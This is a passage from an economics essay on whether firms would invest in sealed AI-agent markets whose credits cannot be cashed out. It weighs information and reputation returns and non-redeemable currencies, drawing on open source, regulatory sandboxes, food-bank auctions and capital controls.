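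All three authors work at Karela Technologies, which released the data and analysis code to anyone who wants them but kept the simulation platform to itself. It seems odd for a company to pay for knowledge and then give it away. The economist Nathan Rosenberg's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990) considers a similar puzzle, which is why firms don't leave basic research to universities when they can seldom keep the findings to themselves. Part of his answer was that the first firm to learn something can gain a lead before the others catch up. Another part was that a firm has to do some research of its own to understand and use other people's discoveries, and he compared the expense to buying admission to a network of information. A logistics company might run a few agents in a sealed market for this reason, so that some of its staff understand agent markets by the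 time it needs to use one. But a firm buys admission once, in a fairly fixed amount, so Rosenberg's account better explains why a company would take part than why it would send fifty agents and keep them there.

In each of the three markets, the organisation that ran it (Anthropic, Princeton or Karela Technologies) also supplied all the agents, so no outside firm had to decide whether to send its own agents at its own expense. Developers also buy or build their own training environments and control them completely. So far, then, there is evidence that firms will pay for closed environments of their own, but not that they will join somebody else's.

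They may be reluctant to, because rivals in a shared market can learn the same lessons from the same trades. Barber and Denain report that some developers build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and that an environment costs four to five times as much if the seller promises not to sell it to anyone else. That price difference overstates the value of secrecy, since the seller also wants compensation for the customers it turns away, but it suggests that firms care who else is learning.

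On the other hand, a firm that trades in an open economy will meet agents built by strangers, with models and instructions it has never seen. It cannot easily simulate those in a private market by running copies of its own agent. Karten and colleagues trained their model against a fixed opponent and say they have not tested it against competitors that keep adapting. A sealed market shared by many deployers would be a good place to run that test, and some firms would presumably pay for it.

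### How many agents a lesson is worth

Even if the information is a real return and firms will join a shared sealed market to get it, the critic can still reply that a firm learns less from each additional agent it deploys than from the last.

A simple formula illustrates how this affects the participation condition. Suppose *n* agents together give their deployer an information return of 12,000 × √*n* dollars a month. The 12,000 is invented, as is the $1,200 a month that each agent costs. With one agent the return is $12,000 a month, but it takes four agents to double that and a hundred to multiply it by ten.

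The firm should add agents as long as each one adds more than it costs. The twenty-fifth adds $1,212 and the twenty-sixth $1,188, so the firm deploys 25. (With calculus, the marginal return is 6,000/√*n*, which equals the $1,200 cost of an agent when *n* is 25.) If each agent instead costs $3,000, including forgone profit, the fourth adds $3,215 and the fifth only $2,833, so the firm deploys 4.

| Agents | Information return | Gain if each costs $1,200 | Gain if each costs $3,000 |
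|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $10,800 | $9,000 |
| 4 | $24,000 | $19,200 | $12,000 |
| 25 | $60,000 | $30,000 | −$15,000 |
| 50 | $84,853 | $24,853 | −$65,147 |
| 100 | $120,000 | $0 | −$180,000 |

The logistics company would profit from keeping all fifty of its agents at $1,200 each, but it would profit more by withdrawing half of them. An operator who checked only whether firms profited overall would expect up to a hundred agents from each firm but would get 25.

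Under this formula, the number of agents falls with the square of their cost. If each agent costs two and a half times as much, there are fewer than a sixth as many, and the firm's total spending falls from $30,000 a month to $12,000. If the most capable agents are also the most expensive, as they usually are, the information return attracts many ordinary agents and few good ones.

These results depend heavily on the square-root assumption, for which there is no direct evidence. If the return grew with *n* to the power 0.3 instead, the firm would deploy 5 of the $1,200 agents. At a power of 0.8 it would deploy 32,768. The critic's conclusion therefore depends on the return flattening quickly, which the argument so far has only assumed.

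Training practice gives some support for the assumption. Developers drop a task when the model passes it about 70 percent of the time, because it learns little from further attempts, and Barber and Denain write that without diverse tasks, extra computing risks going to waste. So the return from any one environment does seem to flatten, though the return from environments as a whole apparently hasn't, since developers keep buying new ones. If the agents in a sealed economy settle into a routine, as the hoarders of Pokhara did for weeks, the economy is a single environment and firms will soon have learned what they can from it. If new agents keep arriving with new strategies, it might keep supplying new environments without anyone having to build them.

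The formula also assumes that a firm learns no more from an expensive agent than from a cheap one, which is probably wrong. In all three markets the choice of model greatly affected what happened, so a firm cannot find out how its best agent will behave by watching a cheaper one. If the firm learned two and a half times as much from the $3,000 agents, with a return of 30,000 × √*n*, it would go back to deploying 25 of them and spend $75,000 a month. A difference that large seems quite plausible for a developer about to sell its most capable model, but the logistics company could learn most of what it needs about prices and delivery times from the cheap agents.

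The value of a lesson differs even more between firms than between agents. A developer can offer an improved model to all its customers, so a small improvement may be worth millions. A company that just uses agents can apply what it learns only to its own business. If its lessons are worth a tenth of the figure above, its first $1,200 agent breaks even and a second would lose money. This suggests that AI developers and researchers will pay for sealed markets and ordinary businesses will mostly stay away, which fits the cases described here.

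The market could be large even if each firm sends a limited number of agents. A thousand firms with 25 agents each would supply 25,000, and the critic would have to explain why that was not enough. But each firm would have to value what it learns even though the other 999 are learning it too. If sharing cut the return to a quarter or a fifth of what it would otherwise be, each firm would send only one or two agents. Firms would also have less reason to pay if they could read the results afterwards, as anyone can with the Pokhara data, so an operator might have to offer grants.

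Even a firm that joins to train its model has little reason to stay. Once the model has learned what it can from the market, the firm does better to take the model out and put it to work for customers. The sealed economy therefore loses its agents as they become capable. The firm's spending on training counts as productive investment in that economy only while the trained agents remain there.

The information return also depends on open markets. A better trading agent is worth paying for because it can trade in them. If regulators sealed every agent economy to prevent contagion, a developer could still train such an agent but would have nowhere profitable to use it, and much of that return would disappear. Research and training can therefore justify investment in a sealed market that exists alongside open ones, but would be much less likely to do so if sealed markets replaced the open ones.

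## The reply that reputation is return enough

A firm that has learned all it can from a sealed market may still want to be seen doing well there. Suppose the logistics company's agents complete 4,000 trades in a year, pay on time and never break a contract. If the operator publishes that record, outside customers may hire the company to buy for them, investors may back it, and good engineers may apply to work there. The company still cannot redeem its credits, so *e* stays at zero in the participation condition, but the reputation return raises *B*.

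### Working for recognition

Open-source software is the classic case of people working for recognition. Anyone may read, copy and change its code, and thousands of programmers have written it without pay. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) asked why skilled people would do this and studied four projects: the Apache web server, the Linux operating system, the Perl programming language and the email program Sendmail.

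Lerner and Tirole assume that programmers, like anyone else, weigh what they gain against what they give up. They mainly give up time that could have gone into a job or a degree. Some benefits are immediate, such as fixing a fault in a program they use or having fun. Others come later, such as job offers, venture capital and the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole call these later benefits the "signaling incentive" because they all depend on showing talent to other people.

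This incentive is stronger when the right people can see the performance, when effort strongly affects it, and when it reveals a lot about talent. Open source makes performance especially visible. An outsider can read the code, see who wrote each part, and judge whether the problem was hard and the solution clever, while the buyer of a closed commercial program can see only whether it works.

Lerner and Tirole point out that IBM and other companies hired Apache contributors, and that the founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had first shown their talent in open source. These are success stories, so they don't show how often recognition pays. Wage data are more informative. Among contributors to three Apache projects between 1998 and 2002, contributing more did not lead to higher wages, but those who reached a higher rank in Apache's merit-based hierarchy earned 13 to 27 percent more, after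 allowing for experience.

An operator could make performance in a sealed market just as visible by publishing every trade, but the trades may not reveal much about the deployer. If the logistics company's agents run on a rented model, much of the credit belongs to the model's developer, and a customer could rent the same model directly. Like the information return, the reputation return is therefore probably larger for firms that build agents than for firms that only use them.

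Companies also support open source for different reasons than individuals do. Lerner and Tirole argue that a company contributes when it sells something that goes with the free program. Red Hat, for example, earns more from technical support if more people use Linux. Lerner and Tirole still expect such subsidies to stay limited, because other companies share the benefit. This return depends on people using the software, so it comes through the work channel, not reputation. Open source is good evidence that recognition motivates people, but much weaker evidence that it would persuade a finance director to pay for fifty agents.

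Recognition also steers effort towards work that gets noticed. Lerner and Tirole expect it to give programmers little reason to provide technical support or build easy-to-use interfaces, because the people who use these cannot judge the programming. A sealed market that relied on reputation might likewise attract many clever traders but few agents willing to check invoices. It might also struggle to start. Programmers prefer projects they expect others to join, so the same project can succeed or fail depending on those expectations, and a new market has no audience yet.

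### Fundraising after a regulator's test

More direct evidence about firms comes from the United Kingdom. The Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator there, opened a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms test new products on a limited number of customers for six months, with help from a case officer. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, followed 56 of these firms between 2014 and mid-2019. The firms entered in five batches, so the researchers could compare those that had already entered with those that would enter later.

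After entering, a firm raised about 15 percent more capital, or roughly $700,000. Its chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average of 6 percent. The 15 percent estimate is imprecise because there were so few firms, and its standard error implies a range from about 2 to 27 percent.

Selection could explain some of this. The regulator accepted 118 of 375 applicants and looked for genuine innovation, so investors might have backed the same firms anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much of the problem, since the regulator accepted both. Before entering, firms also showed no sign of raising more money than later entrants. Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered, and found almost the same result. But they matched on age, location, industry, stage of business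 and the chief executive's gender, not on product quality, which the regulator was judging. A better test would compare accepted firms with those that narrowly missed, but the regulator does not publish the names of those it rejects.

Neither comparison fully accounts for timing. A firm may apply just as its product becomes ready for investors, or postpone fundraising until it can mention the regulator's approval. In both cases some of the money would have come anyway, and the researchers warn that entry "is not random". But selection probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Capital from investors new to the firm rose by 4.1 percent, against 2.5 percent from those who had invested before, and foreign investors responded more than British ones. New and foreign investors knew the least about the firm, so they would learn the most from a regulator's approval.

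It is less clear that a record earned *inside* the sandbox made the difference. Funding was already higher in the first quarter after entry, before firms had finished their six-month tests, so investors were probably responding to the regulator's decision to let the firm in. An agent economy open to any deployer would not provide that signal, and one that turned away two thirds of applicants would have fewer agents. Some of the gain may also have come from the case officer's legal advice rather than from reputation, since firms whose chief executive had a background in law gained only about half as much as the others.

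Two more differences limit the comparison with a sealed economy. The firms tested their products on real customers, so their work was not sealed off from the outside economy. The $700,000 was also capital, and investors normally expect a share of the company in return, so only part of it would count towards *B*. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found that the same scheme also benefited others besides the participants. If outsiders benefit too, a firm has some reason to stay out and let its rivals join.

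### Trading for play money

Play-money forecasting markets are closer to being sealed. On NewsFutures, members received free play money and traded contracts that paid 100 units if a particular team won. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared NewsFutures prices for 208 American football games in late 2003 with prices on TradeSports, where people bet their own money.

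The two markets were almost equally accurate. The team that traders favoured won 139 times on NewsFutures and 135 times on TradeSports. The average forecasting error was 0.436 with play money and 0.439 with real money. Giving both teams an even chance in every game would have scored 0.5. When the researchers entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people, NewsFutures came 11th and TradeSports 12th.

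The play money had some value, because the richest players could use it each month to bid for a few real prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The lead author was also chief executive of NewsFutures. Football is also an easy subject for a market without money, since newspapers and bookmakers have already done most of the research. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that real money may be better at getting people to look for new information, while play money gives more weight to good forecasters, because players can get rich only by predicting correctly.

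Later evidence is mixed. In a statistical comparison, real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets for events other than sport. But Hypermind (2026), a company that runs a play-money market, reports that its forecasts are about as accurate as those of Polymarket and Kalshi, two large real-money exchanges. Hypermind is assessing its own product, but its report suggests that play money can work beyond football.

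For investment, however, what participants must put in matters more than how accurate the result is. About 100 people traded on each game at NewsFutures, and a fan could do so in a few minutes at no risk. Bragging rights and an occasional prize are enough to motivate that. A capable agent at $1,200 a month is a much larger commitment, and firms would need such agents mainly for questions that can't be answered by reading the newspaper.

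### A record that outsiders can check

An agent's reputation has value outside the sealed economy only if outsiders can see it and have reason to believe it. The signed certificate that Tomašev and colleagues propose would meet part of this need. A customer who trusts the operator's signature must still check that the agent they are dealing with is the one named in the certificate, which requires the agent to have a lasting identity.

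*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes one such reputation system, ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. Its identity registry gives each agent a token as a permanent identifier, and its reputation registry lets clients attach public feedback to that identifier. A validation registry holds other evidence, such as cryptographic proofs. The standard provides what the paper calls "protocol identity" but not "economic identity", which would tie the agent to a person or firm that others can hold responsible. An owner can therefore abandon an agent with a bad record and register a new one cheaply.

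A permanent identifier does not guarantee that the agent behind it stays the same. The logistics company could earn its record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. Customers would not know unless the certificate named the model and they could check which one was running. The company might also sell the identifier and its record to another firm for dollars. It would then have turned reputation earned inside the economy into outside money, which the seal was supposed to prevent. An operator could prevent such sales by tying each record to a named company, which would also make the record more believable.

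Sealing the money makes records easier to fake. Gatta and colleagues point out that one owner can run many agents that trade with each other and rate each other well. On an ordinary marketplace, fake sales usually incur fees, and perhaps taxes, in real money. In a market sealed for money, the owner loses only credits it could not have redeemed and the cost of computing. To prevent this, an operator would have to find out who owns each agent and exclude trades between agents with the same owner.

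### Cashing in a reputation

Gatta and colleagues treat reputation as capital that is valuable only for the future business it brings. In their model it has two parts, the rating and the amount of evidence behind it, so a perfect rating based on three trades attracts little business. In each period an agent can serve its customers honestly and collect a fee, or take what they have entrusted to it and start again with a damaged record or a new identity.

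Suppose customers entrust an agent with $10,000 per period. The agent's fee is 6 percent, and it can keep 70 percent if it cheats. Gatta and colleagues use these shares in their simulations. The agent can therefore take $7,000 once by cheating or earn $600 every period by staying honest. If a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents now, the honest income is worth $600/(1 − 0.9), or $6,000, so cheating is more profitable. If that dollar is worth 95 cents now, the honest income is worth $12,000, so the agent should stay honest.

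This leaves out the cost of starting again and the income from the new identity. It also assumes that reputation changes very slowly. Under that assumption, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation whenever

θ > *f* / (1 − β)

where θ is the share the agent can steal, *f* is the fee, and β is the present value of a dollar in the next period. The amount of business does not appear in the formula, because a better reputation increases both the honest income and the amount there is to steal. One might expect agents with the best records to be the safest, since they have the most to lose, but when this inequality holds they are the most tempted.

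In a market sealed for money, θ is effectively zero, because a deployer cannot spend stolen credits outside. The danger comes when it takes a good record out of the market and customers trust it with dollars. A fraudster could regard a year of honest trading inside as the price of one large theft outside. The boundary would have stopped the money but let through the trust that made the theft possible. Customers who anticipate this will discount every record from the market, which also reduces the return to honest firms. (The model is a theoretical one, and does not estimate how common such fraud would be.)

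The model also gives some support to treating reputation as a return. Recent evidence counts for more than old evidence, so a firm that withdraws its agents gradually loses its record. A firm that relies on its standing in a sealed market therefore has to keep trading there, whereas a developer can take a trained AI model out and never come back.

### How many firms a ranking can pay

Reputation is often a rank, and few firms can be near the top. Lerner and Tirole cite an analysis of 3,149 open-source projects. More than three quarters of the nearly 13,000 contributors contributed only once, while the top tenth wrote 72 percent of the code. Recognition persuaded many people to try open source, but only a few to invest heavily in it.

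A standard economic model of contests gives an estimate of how much investment a ranking could attract. Suppose *n* identical firms compete for first place, which brings outside business worth *W* in profit, say $100,000 a month, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each firm then does best to spend *W*(*n* − 1)/*n*², for an expected profit of *W*/*n*².

| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
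|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 | $16,000 | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $1,960 | $98,000 | $40 |

Total spending never reaches $100,000, however many firms join. With fifty firms, each can afford only one or two agents at $1,200 a month. If joining also costs a firm $1,000 a month in staff time, at most ten will find it worthwhile. A larger prize would support more agents, but the prize's value depends on outside customers, and the operator cannot increase it by issuing credits.

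Some of the spending would also go on gaming the ranking. Public leaderboards for AI models face the same problem when a developer can test several versions and publish only the best result. Suppose luck moves an agent's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. A firm that enters ten equally good agents under different names can expect the highest scorer to land about 15 points above its true ability. If customers see only that agent, they will overrate the firm. The market would have ten agents instead of one, but the extra nine would serve only to give the firm more chances at a high score.

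An operator could avoid the limits of a ranking by certifying every agent that meets a fixed standard. The British regulator did something similar, since one firm could gain from its approval without displacing another. But a certificate is most useful to a firm that customers and investors do not yet know. In Cornelli and colleagues' estimates, firms less than four years old raised about 11 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, and older firms only about 3 percent more. Certificates would therefore mostly attract newcomers rather than the large AI developers, which have the most capable agents but are already known to customers.

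## The view that money can be sealed if the work gets out

A useful product benefits whoever receives it, while reputation helps a deployer only if outsiders notice it. This suggests a compromise in which the operator never redeems credits for dollars, but the credits can buy things that deployers can use outside the economy, such as computing time, data or finished work. The best evidence that such a currency can work comes from a charity.

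### How food banks bid for food

Feeding America passes on donated food to about 210 regional food banks across the United States. Until 2005 it used a queue, offering each truckload to the food bank that had received the least food relative to the poverty in its area. The food bank had a few hours to accept, and a load it refused still counted as food it had received. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, explains that this went wrong because food banks get about three quarters of their food from other donors, and Feeding America did not know what they already had. For example, it offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which had a warehouse full of them.

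Charging dollars would have shown which food banks wanted which loads, but it would have favoured those good at raising funds. A group that included the economist Prendergast instead designed a currency called shares. Each food bank received an initial budget of shares in proportion to its need, which depends mainly on the number of poor people in its area. About 50 truckloads appear on a website each weekday. Food banks submit sealed bids by noon or 4 pm, and the highest bidder takes the load and pays its bid.

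At midnight the system returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks, again in proportion to need. If the day's winners spent 10,000 shares, a food bank with 2 percent of the total need gets 200, whether or not it bought anything. The total number of shares therefore stays the same, and Feeding America adds more only when the supply of food grows. A food bank cannot sell its shares for money or spend them outside the auctions.

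The bids revealed preferences that nobody had guessed. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. The system is still running, and Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) follows a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but was outbid on a truckload of baby formula, which went for 40,000.

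Food banks joined in quickly. Prendergast (2016), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, reports that 97 percent of them won at least one load in the first seven months, even though bidding takes time and the winner has to pay for transport in dollars. So organisations will spend real money and effort to use a currency they can never redeem if it buys something they want.

### Where the extra food came from

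For investment, it matters more whether shares led anyone to supply more food than they otherwise would have. Supply rose by about 100 million pounds, or 35 percent, in the year around the change. Prendergast's 2017 article puts the increase at just over 50 million pounds in the first year, but *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022), the published version of the 2016 paper, again puts it at more than 100 million. Some of the increase may have had other causes. For example, Hurricane Katrina struck two months after the system started, and disasters tend to bring in donations.

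Only about 12 million pounds a year of the increase came from food banks. They can auction food they don't need and keep the shares the winner pays, minus a 10 percent tax. This is the part of the system most like an agent economy, because members earn credits by supplying something. The rest of the increase came from manufacturers and shops, which never receive shares. They donate for reasons such as taxes and freeing up warehouse space. The auctions probably helped by letting Feeding America accept loads it would once have turned down for fear of not placing them in time. It can now show each load to every food bank at once, and pay a food bank up to 2,000 shares to take a load that nobody wants.

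Altmann's *Choice by Design* examines 26,617 of the auctions, held between 2014 and 2017, and finds that food sold by members made up just 4.5 percent of the lots. The food banks that relied most on the system almost never sold anything, which Altmann attributes partly to the tax and the extra transport. Altmann still estimates that switching from the queue to the auctions did as much good as having 32.7 percent more food to give out. But that gain came from sending the same food to the places that needed it most. The shares drew out only a little more food from the food banks themselves.

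### Karma

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) developed a general theory of such currencies in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*. Their currency, karma, has no use outside the system that issues it. Two people at a time, drawn from a large population, compete for something only one of them can have, such as the nearest free taxi at rush hour. Each bids some of their karma, and the higher bidder wins. Depending on the rule, the winner pays the bid either to the loser or into a pool that the system shares out among everybody.

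Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen start with 10 points each. On Monday Ana has a flight to catch and bids 6 for a taxi, while Ben, who is in no hurry, bids 2. On Tuesday Ben is in a hurry and bids 6 against Ana's 1.

| | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Winner pays loser: after Monday | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Winner pays loser: after Tuesday | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Winner pays everybody: after Monday | 6 | 12 | 12 |
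| Winner pays everybody: after Tuesday | 8 | 8 | 14 |

The total is always 30. Ana and Ben each got the taxi when they needed it most, and neither paid extra for it. Under the second rule, Chen gains 4 points without giving way to anyone.

Elokda and colleagues simulated 200 users who each competed 1,000 times. Losing usually harmed a user by 1 unit, but occasionally by 10. When users cared about the future, they saved their karma for urgent occasions, and the outcome was nearly as efficient as if an all-knowing planner had always served the person in greater need. When users cared only about the present, they bid everything every time, and if winners paid losers, the result was no better than tossing a coin. Prendergast similarly thinks that shares worked because food banks expect to be around for a long time and because over a million pounds of food arrives every day, so a bidder who waits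 will soon find something worth buying.

Karma rewards people for giving way, not for producing something. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) uses a highway with priority lanes as its main example. Drivers bid karma to use the fast lanes, and at the end of each day the system shares out the karma the winners spent. A driver who stays in the slow lane today can go faster tomorrow, but no one earns karma by building another lane.

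### Google's internal market for computing

A company's internal market is a closer parallel to AI agents. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment with one at Google. The company gave its engineering teams "budget dollars", an internal allowance, and let them trade quotas of processors, memory and disk space in its data centres with one another and with the company. It held six auctions over several months, with around 100 bidders, and set higher starting prices in the more crowded clusters of machines.

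Some large teams sold their quotas in expensive clusters and moved to cheaper ones. Others paid a large premium to stay rather than re-engineer their software. The auctions also led teams to make their services easier to move and to use less of whatever was scarce. This counts as productive investment because engineers changed their software in response to prices in an internal currency, and the same machines could then do more work.

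Google, however, paid the engineers' salaries, bought the machines and kept the savings. A team did not have to ask whether its budget dollars would cover its wages. The market could therefore guide investment that the company was already funding, but an independent firm would need some other source of money before it could respond in the same way. (The teams also learned to profit from price differences between one auction and the next, and Google redesigned its budgeting partly to discourage hoarding.)

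Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that researchers propose markets like this again every few years, but that the idea has not caught on in practice. One reason may be uncertainty. AuYoung, Chun and colleagues (2007), in *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, ran auctions for two shared research networks and found that some users could not or would not accept the risk of being outbid. The researchers added an option to buy immediately at a higher price. A firm that has to win an auction every month to keep its agents running would have similar worries and more money at stake.

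### Equal budgets and public missions

Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents, drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive the same amount of agent currency, and their agents would bid for shared computing power, datasets, specialised tools or priority in a queue. The outcome passes Dworkin's test of fairness if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets would help offset the advantage of people who can afford better agents, although Tomašev and colleagues concede that a better agent might still bid more cleverly.

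Such an auction needs a pool of resources, and equal budgets give participants little reason to add to it. Suppose 100 firms have equal budgets and one of them contributes $10,000 worth of computing. It can buy only a hundredth of the pool, so it gets back about $100 worth of what it contributed. The operator could give contributors extra credits, but then the budgets would no longer be equal. Feeding America compromises by basing budgets on need, letting food banks earn more by selling, and taxing what they earn. Members supply little of the food, so this compromise seems to have preserved fairness better than it encouraged supply.

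Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "mission economies", in which the market rewards agents for progress towards a public goal. Their ideas for pilot projects include running a university campus's energy grid and sharing out water in a farming district. The benefits would reach outside the market, since the campus would use less electricity. But the university would get the lower bill, while the firm whose agents achieved it would hold credits. Unless the firm also used the campus grid, it would gain nothing it could use.

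Community currencies, which some towns and neighbourhoods issue for local use, have a related problem. Tomašev and colleagues cite researchers who recommend making these currencies non-exchangeable to keep the benefits local. The same researchers find that demand for social activities in such markets tends to be high and supply low, and they call for continuous funding.

### The limit on withdrawals

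An operator that wanted more suppliers might consider allowing redemption after all. But it can pay out only the dollars it has received. If it starts with an empty account, then over any period

withdrawals ≤ outside purchases + deposits + subsidies

where outside purchases are what people outside the market pay for the agents' work, deposits are what participants pay in for credits, and subsidies are what a government or other sponsor contributes. Phil, in *Phil's Views*, an essay from the team behind the online game Axie Infinity, makes the same point to players hoping to earn a living: the game cannot give everyone $6 if they each put in $5.

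Suppose four firms each deposit $1,000 and receive 1,000 credits. Their agents trade for a month, and each costs $900 to run, as in the earlier illustration. Nobody outside buys anything, and the firms have no use for what their agents bought from one another. The operator then redeems every credit for a dollar.

| Firm | Deposit | Withdrawal | Result of trading | Result after the $900 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
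| A | $1,000 | $1,900 | +$900 | $0 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,200 | +$200 | −$700 |
| C | $1,000 | $600 | −$400 | −$1,300 |
| D | $1,000 | $300 | −$700 | −$1,600 |
| Total | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | −$3,600 |

Each firm can redeem its credits in full, so the extractable share is one, but the firms together lose the whole cost of running their agents. Even A, which nearly doubled its deposit, only breaks even. Redemption has only moved money from C and D to A and B. Better agents would change who wins but not the total redeemed, so if all four firms upgraded to more expensive models, their combined loss would grow.

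The operator cannot fix this by giving out more credits. If it gave the firms another 4,000, there would be 8,000 credits but still only $4,000, so it could pay an average of no more than 50 cents per credit. If it kept paying a dollar per credit, the first firms to withdraw would empty the account, and the others would have to wait for new firms to deposit money.

Now suppose a retailer outside the market pays $6,000 for the agents' work. The firms can withdraw up to $10,000 between them, which leaves a joint profit of $2,400 after their deposits and bills. If each agent could also have earned $300 elsewhere, outsiders must pay at least $4,800 a month for the four firms together to do as well as they would have by staying out.

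The buyer can also be a member of the group. If C and D lost credits because they bought forecasts that saved their warehouses $3,000 each, they got good value, and the group is $2,400 better off even though no new money came in. The limit applies only to money, because agents can produce forecasts inside the market but not dollars. The best argument for sealing only the money is that members who want one another's work can all gain without any outside payment.

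### Would a firm build capable agents for such a market?

All these examples involve sharing existing things among members who already want them. Donors supply nearly all the food, the taxi was there before Ana and Ben bid for it, and Google bought the computers. The examples show that credits can get members to take part and reveal what they need, but offer much less evidence that credits would get an independent firm to build something new.

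The logistics company might well join a market of this kind. Suppose it already pays $20,000 a month for traffic and weather forecasts, and agents inside the market sell equally good ones for one credit per dollar it now pays. Each of the company's own agents costs $1,200 a month, including forgone profit, and earns 3,000 credits. Six agents would earn 18,000 credits, saving the company $18,000. A seventh would save the remaining $2,000, which is more than the $1,200 it costs. Unless the market sold something else the company wanted, an eighth would earn credits it couldn't use, so it would send seven agents and keep the other forty-three at home. If the agents earned dollars, the company could spend the extra income on anything, so its need for what the market sells wouldn't limit how many it sent.

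The firm that makes the forecasts has a harder decision. It needs expensive models and skilled staff, and it can't pay for either in credits. If it ships no goods, it also has no use for the logistics company's delivery schedules. Similarly, some food banks that get plenty of food from other donors never spend all their shares, and Feeding America stops giving a food bank more shares once it has saved 200,000. A food bank can let shares pile up because it gets them free, but a forecasting firm that had paid to earn its credits would leave.

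Sealing the money therefore works best when members need roughly as much from one another as they provide. A group of logistics companies that exchanged forecasts, schedules and spare warehouse space might manage this. A specialist AI developer probably wouldn't join them, although a member could pay it dollars for a model and then run the model inside the economy. An outside business would then have paid the developer, which would have no stake in the credits.

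An operator could attract more specialists by letting credits buy something almost every firm needs, most obviously computing time. But computing time is easy to resell. If a firm can buy a dollar's worth with one credit and resell it outside for 80 cents, its extractable share is 0.8, even though the operator has never redeemed a credit. The more widely useful the goods are, the more the credits behave like money. If the operator could detect resale, it could forbid it, but the credits would then be worth less to the specialists it was trying to attract.

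## Whether closed economies elsewhere have attracted investment

The case against sealing depends on the claim that investors put little into a place if they cannot take their gains out. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI agents and outside firms, but multinational companies have long had to decide how much to build in countries that restrict what foreigners may take home. More recently, programmers have built test versions of blockchains, with currencies meant to be worthless, and have had to find people to run them.

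### Countries that hold money back

Capital controls are rules on moving money across a border, and the relevant ones here restrict taking it out of a country. *Can a Liberalization of Capital Outflows Increase Net Capital Inflows?* (Laban and Larrain, 1997) gives several examples. Until 1991, foreign investors in Thailand needed the central bank's permission to take their capital home. Until 1993, Chile required most foreign investors to leave their capital in the country for at least three years.

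*Capital Controls, Liberalizations, and Foreign Direct Investment* (Desai, Foley and Hines, 2006) measures how capital controls affect the foreign affiliates of American companies. After a country lifted its controls, the affiliates' property, plant and equipment grew 6.9 percent a year faster. If that lasted five years, an affiliate would be about 40 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Desai and colleagues think controls discourage investment because they are costly to avoid and make local loans more expensive. Affiliates in countries with controls paid 5.25 percent higher interest on local borrowing than affiliates of the same parent elsewhere.

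This supports the critics of sealing on the point that matters most to them, how much firms invest, but not on the stronger claim that firms will invest nothing. The companies in the study already had operations in these countries, and the controls only slowed their growth. Money was also still leaving. Affiliates under controls were 9.8 percent more likely than others to send dividends to their parent companies. In terms of the participation condition, the study compares a lower extractable share with a higher one, so it provides little evidence about a share of zero.

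Some of the effect may not apply to agent economies. They need not have a local loan market, so more expensive loans might not matter. Governments also often make other reforms around the time they lift capital controls, and those reforms may explain some of the faster growth.

Laban and Larrain studied a surprising pattern in several countries, where net capital inflows rose after it became easier to take money out. Spain removed its remaining limits on investing abroad between late 1989 and April 1991, and its net inflows rose from $9–10 billion in 1987–88 to $30 billion in 1991. In March 1993, Chile cut the minimum time money had to stay in the country from three years to one. Its net inflows were $2.8 billion that year and $4.5 billion the next. Britain, New Zealand, Colombia, Egypt and Mexico had similar experiences, but Thailand did not.

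The dates alone are weak evidence that easier exit attracted investment. Many of these governments made it easier to take money out because money was already coming in and pushing up their exchange rates, so the inflows may have caused the reforms. Laban and Larrain themselves attribute Chile's inflows to its economic and political reforms and its high interest rates, and call the evidence suggestive. Their main contribution is a model of why easier exit could attract investors.

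Suppose an investor with $100 can earn $6 a year elsewhere or $8 in the country. But next year the government may introduce a tax that cuts the $8 to $1. The investor can invest there now, or give up $2 by waiting a year to find out about the tax.

If investors may leave after one year, they have no reason to wait, because they earn $8 and can go home if the tax arrives. If they must stay for two years, an investor caught by the tax earns $1 in the second year instead of $6, a loss of $5. Waiting would cost $2, which is 40 percent of $5, so investing at once is worthwhile only if the chance of the tax is below 40 percent. With a three-year minimum, the possible loss is $10 and the chance must be below 20 percent. These figures ignore discounting, which the model includes. A shorter minimum stay therefore attracts investors who would otherwise have waited, even if nothing else about the country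 has changed.

The reasoning depends on the investment being hard to reverse, and an agent is much easier to move than a factory. The logistics company could withdraw its purchasing agents at any time and use them elsewhere, but it could not recover what it had spent on computing, the credits it had earned, or the cost of anything it had built for this market alone. So the fear of being trapped should hardly affect a firm that rents general-purpose agents by the hour. It should matter a good deal to a firm that would have to train a specialised agent first, and that is the kind of productive investment the operator most needs.

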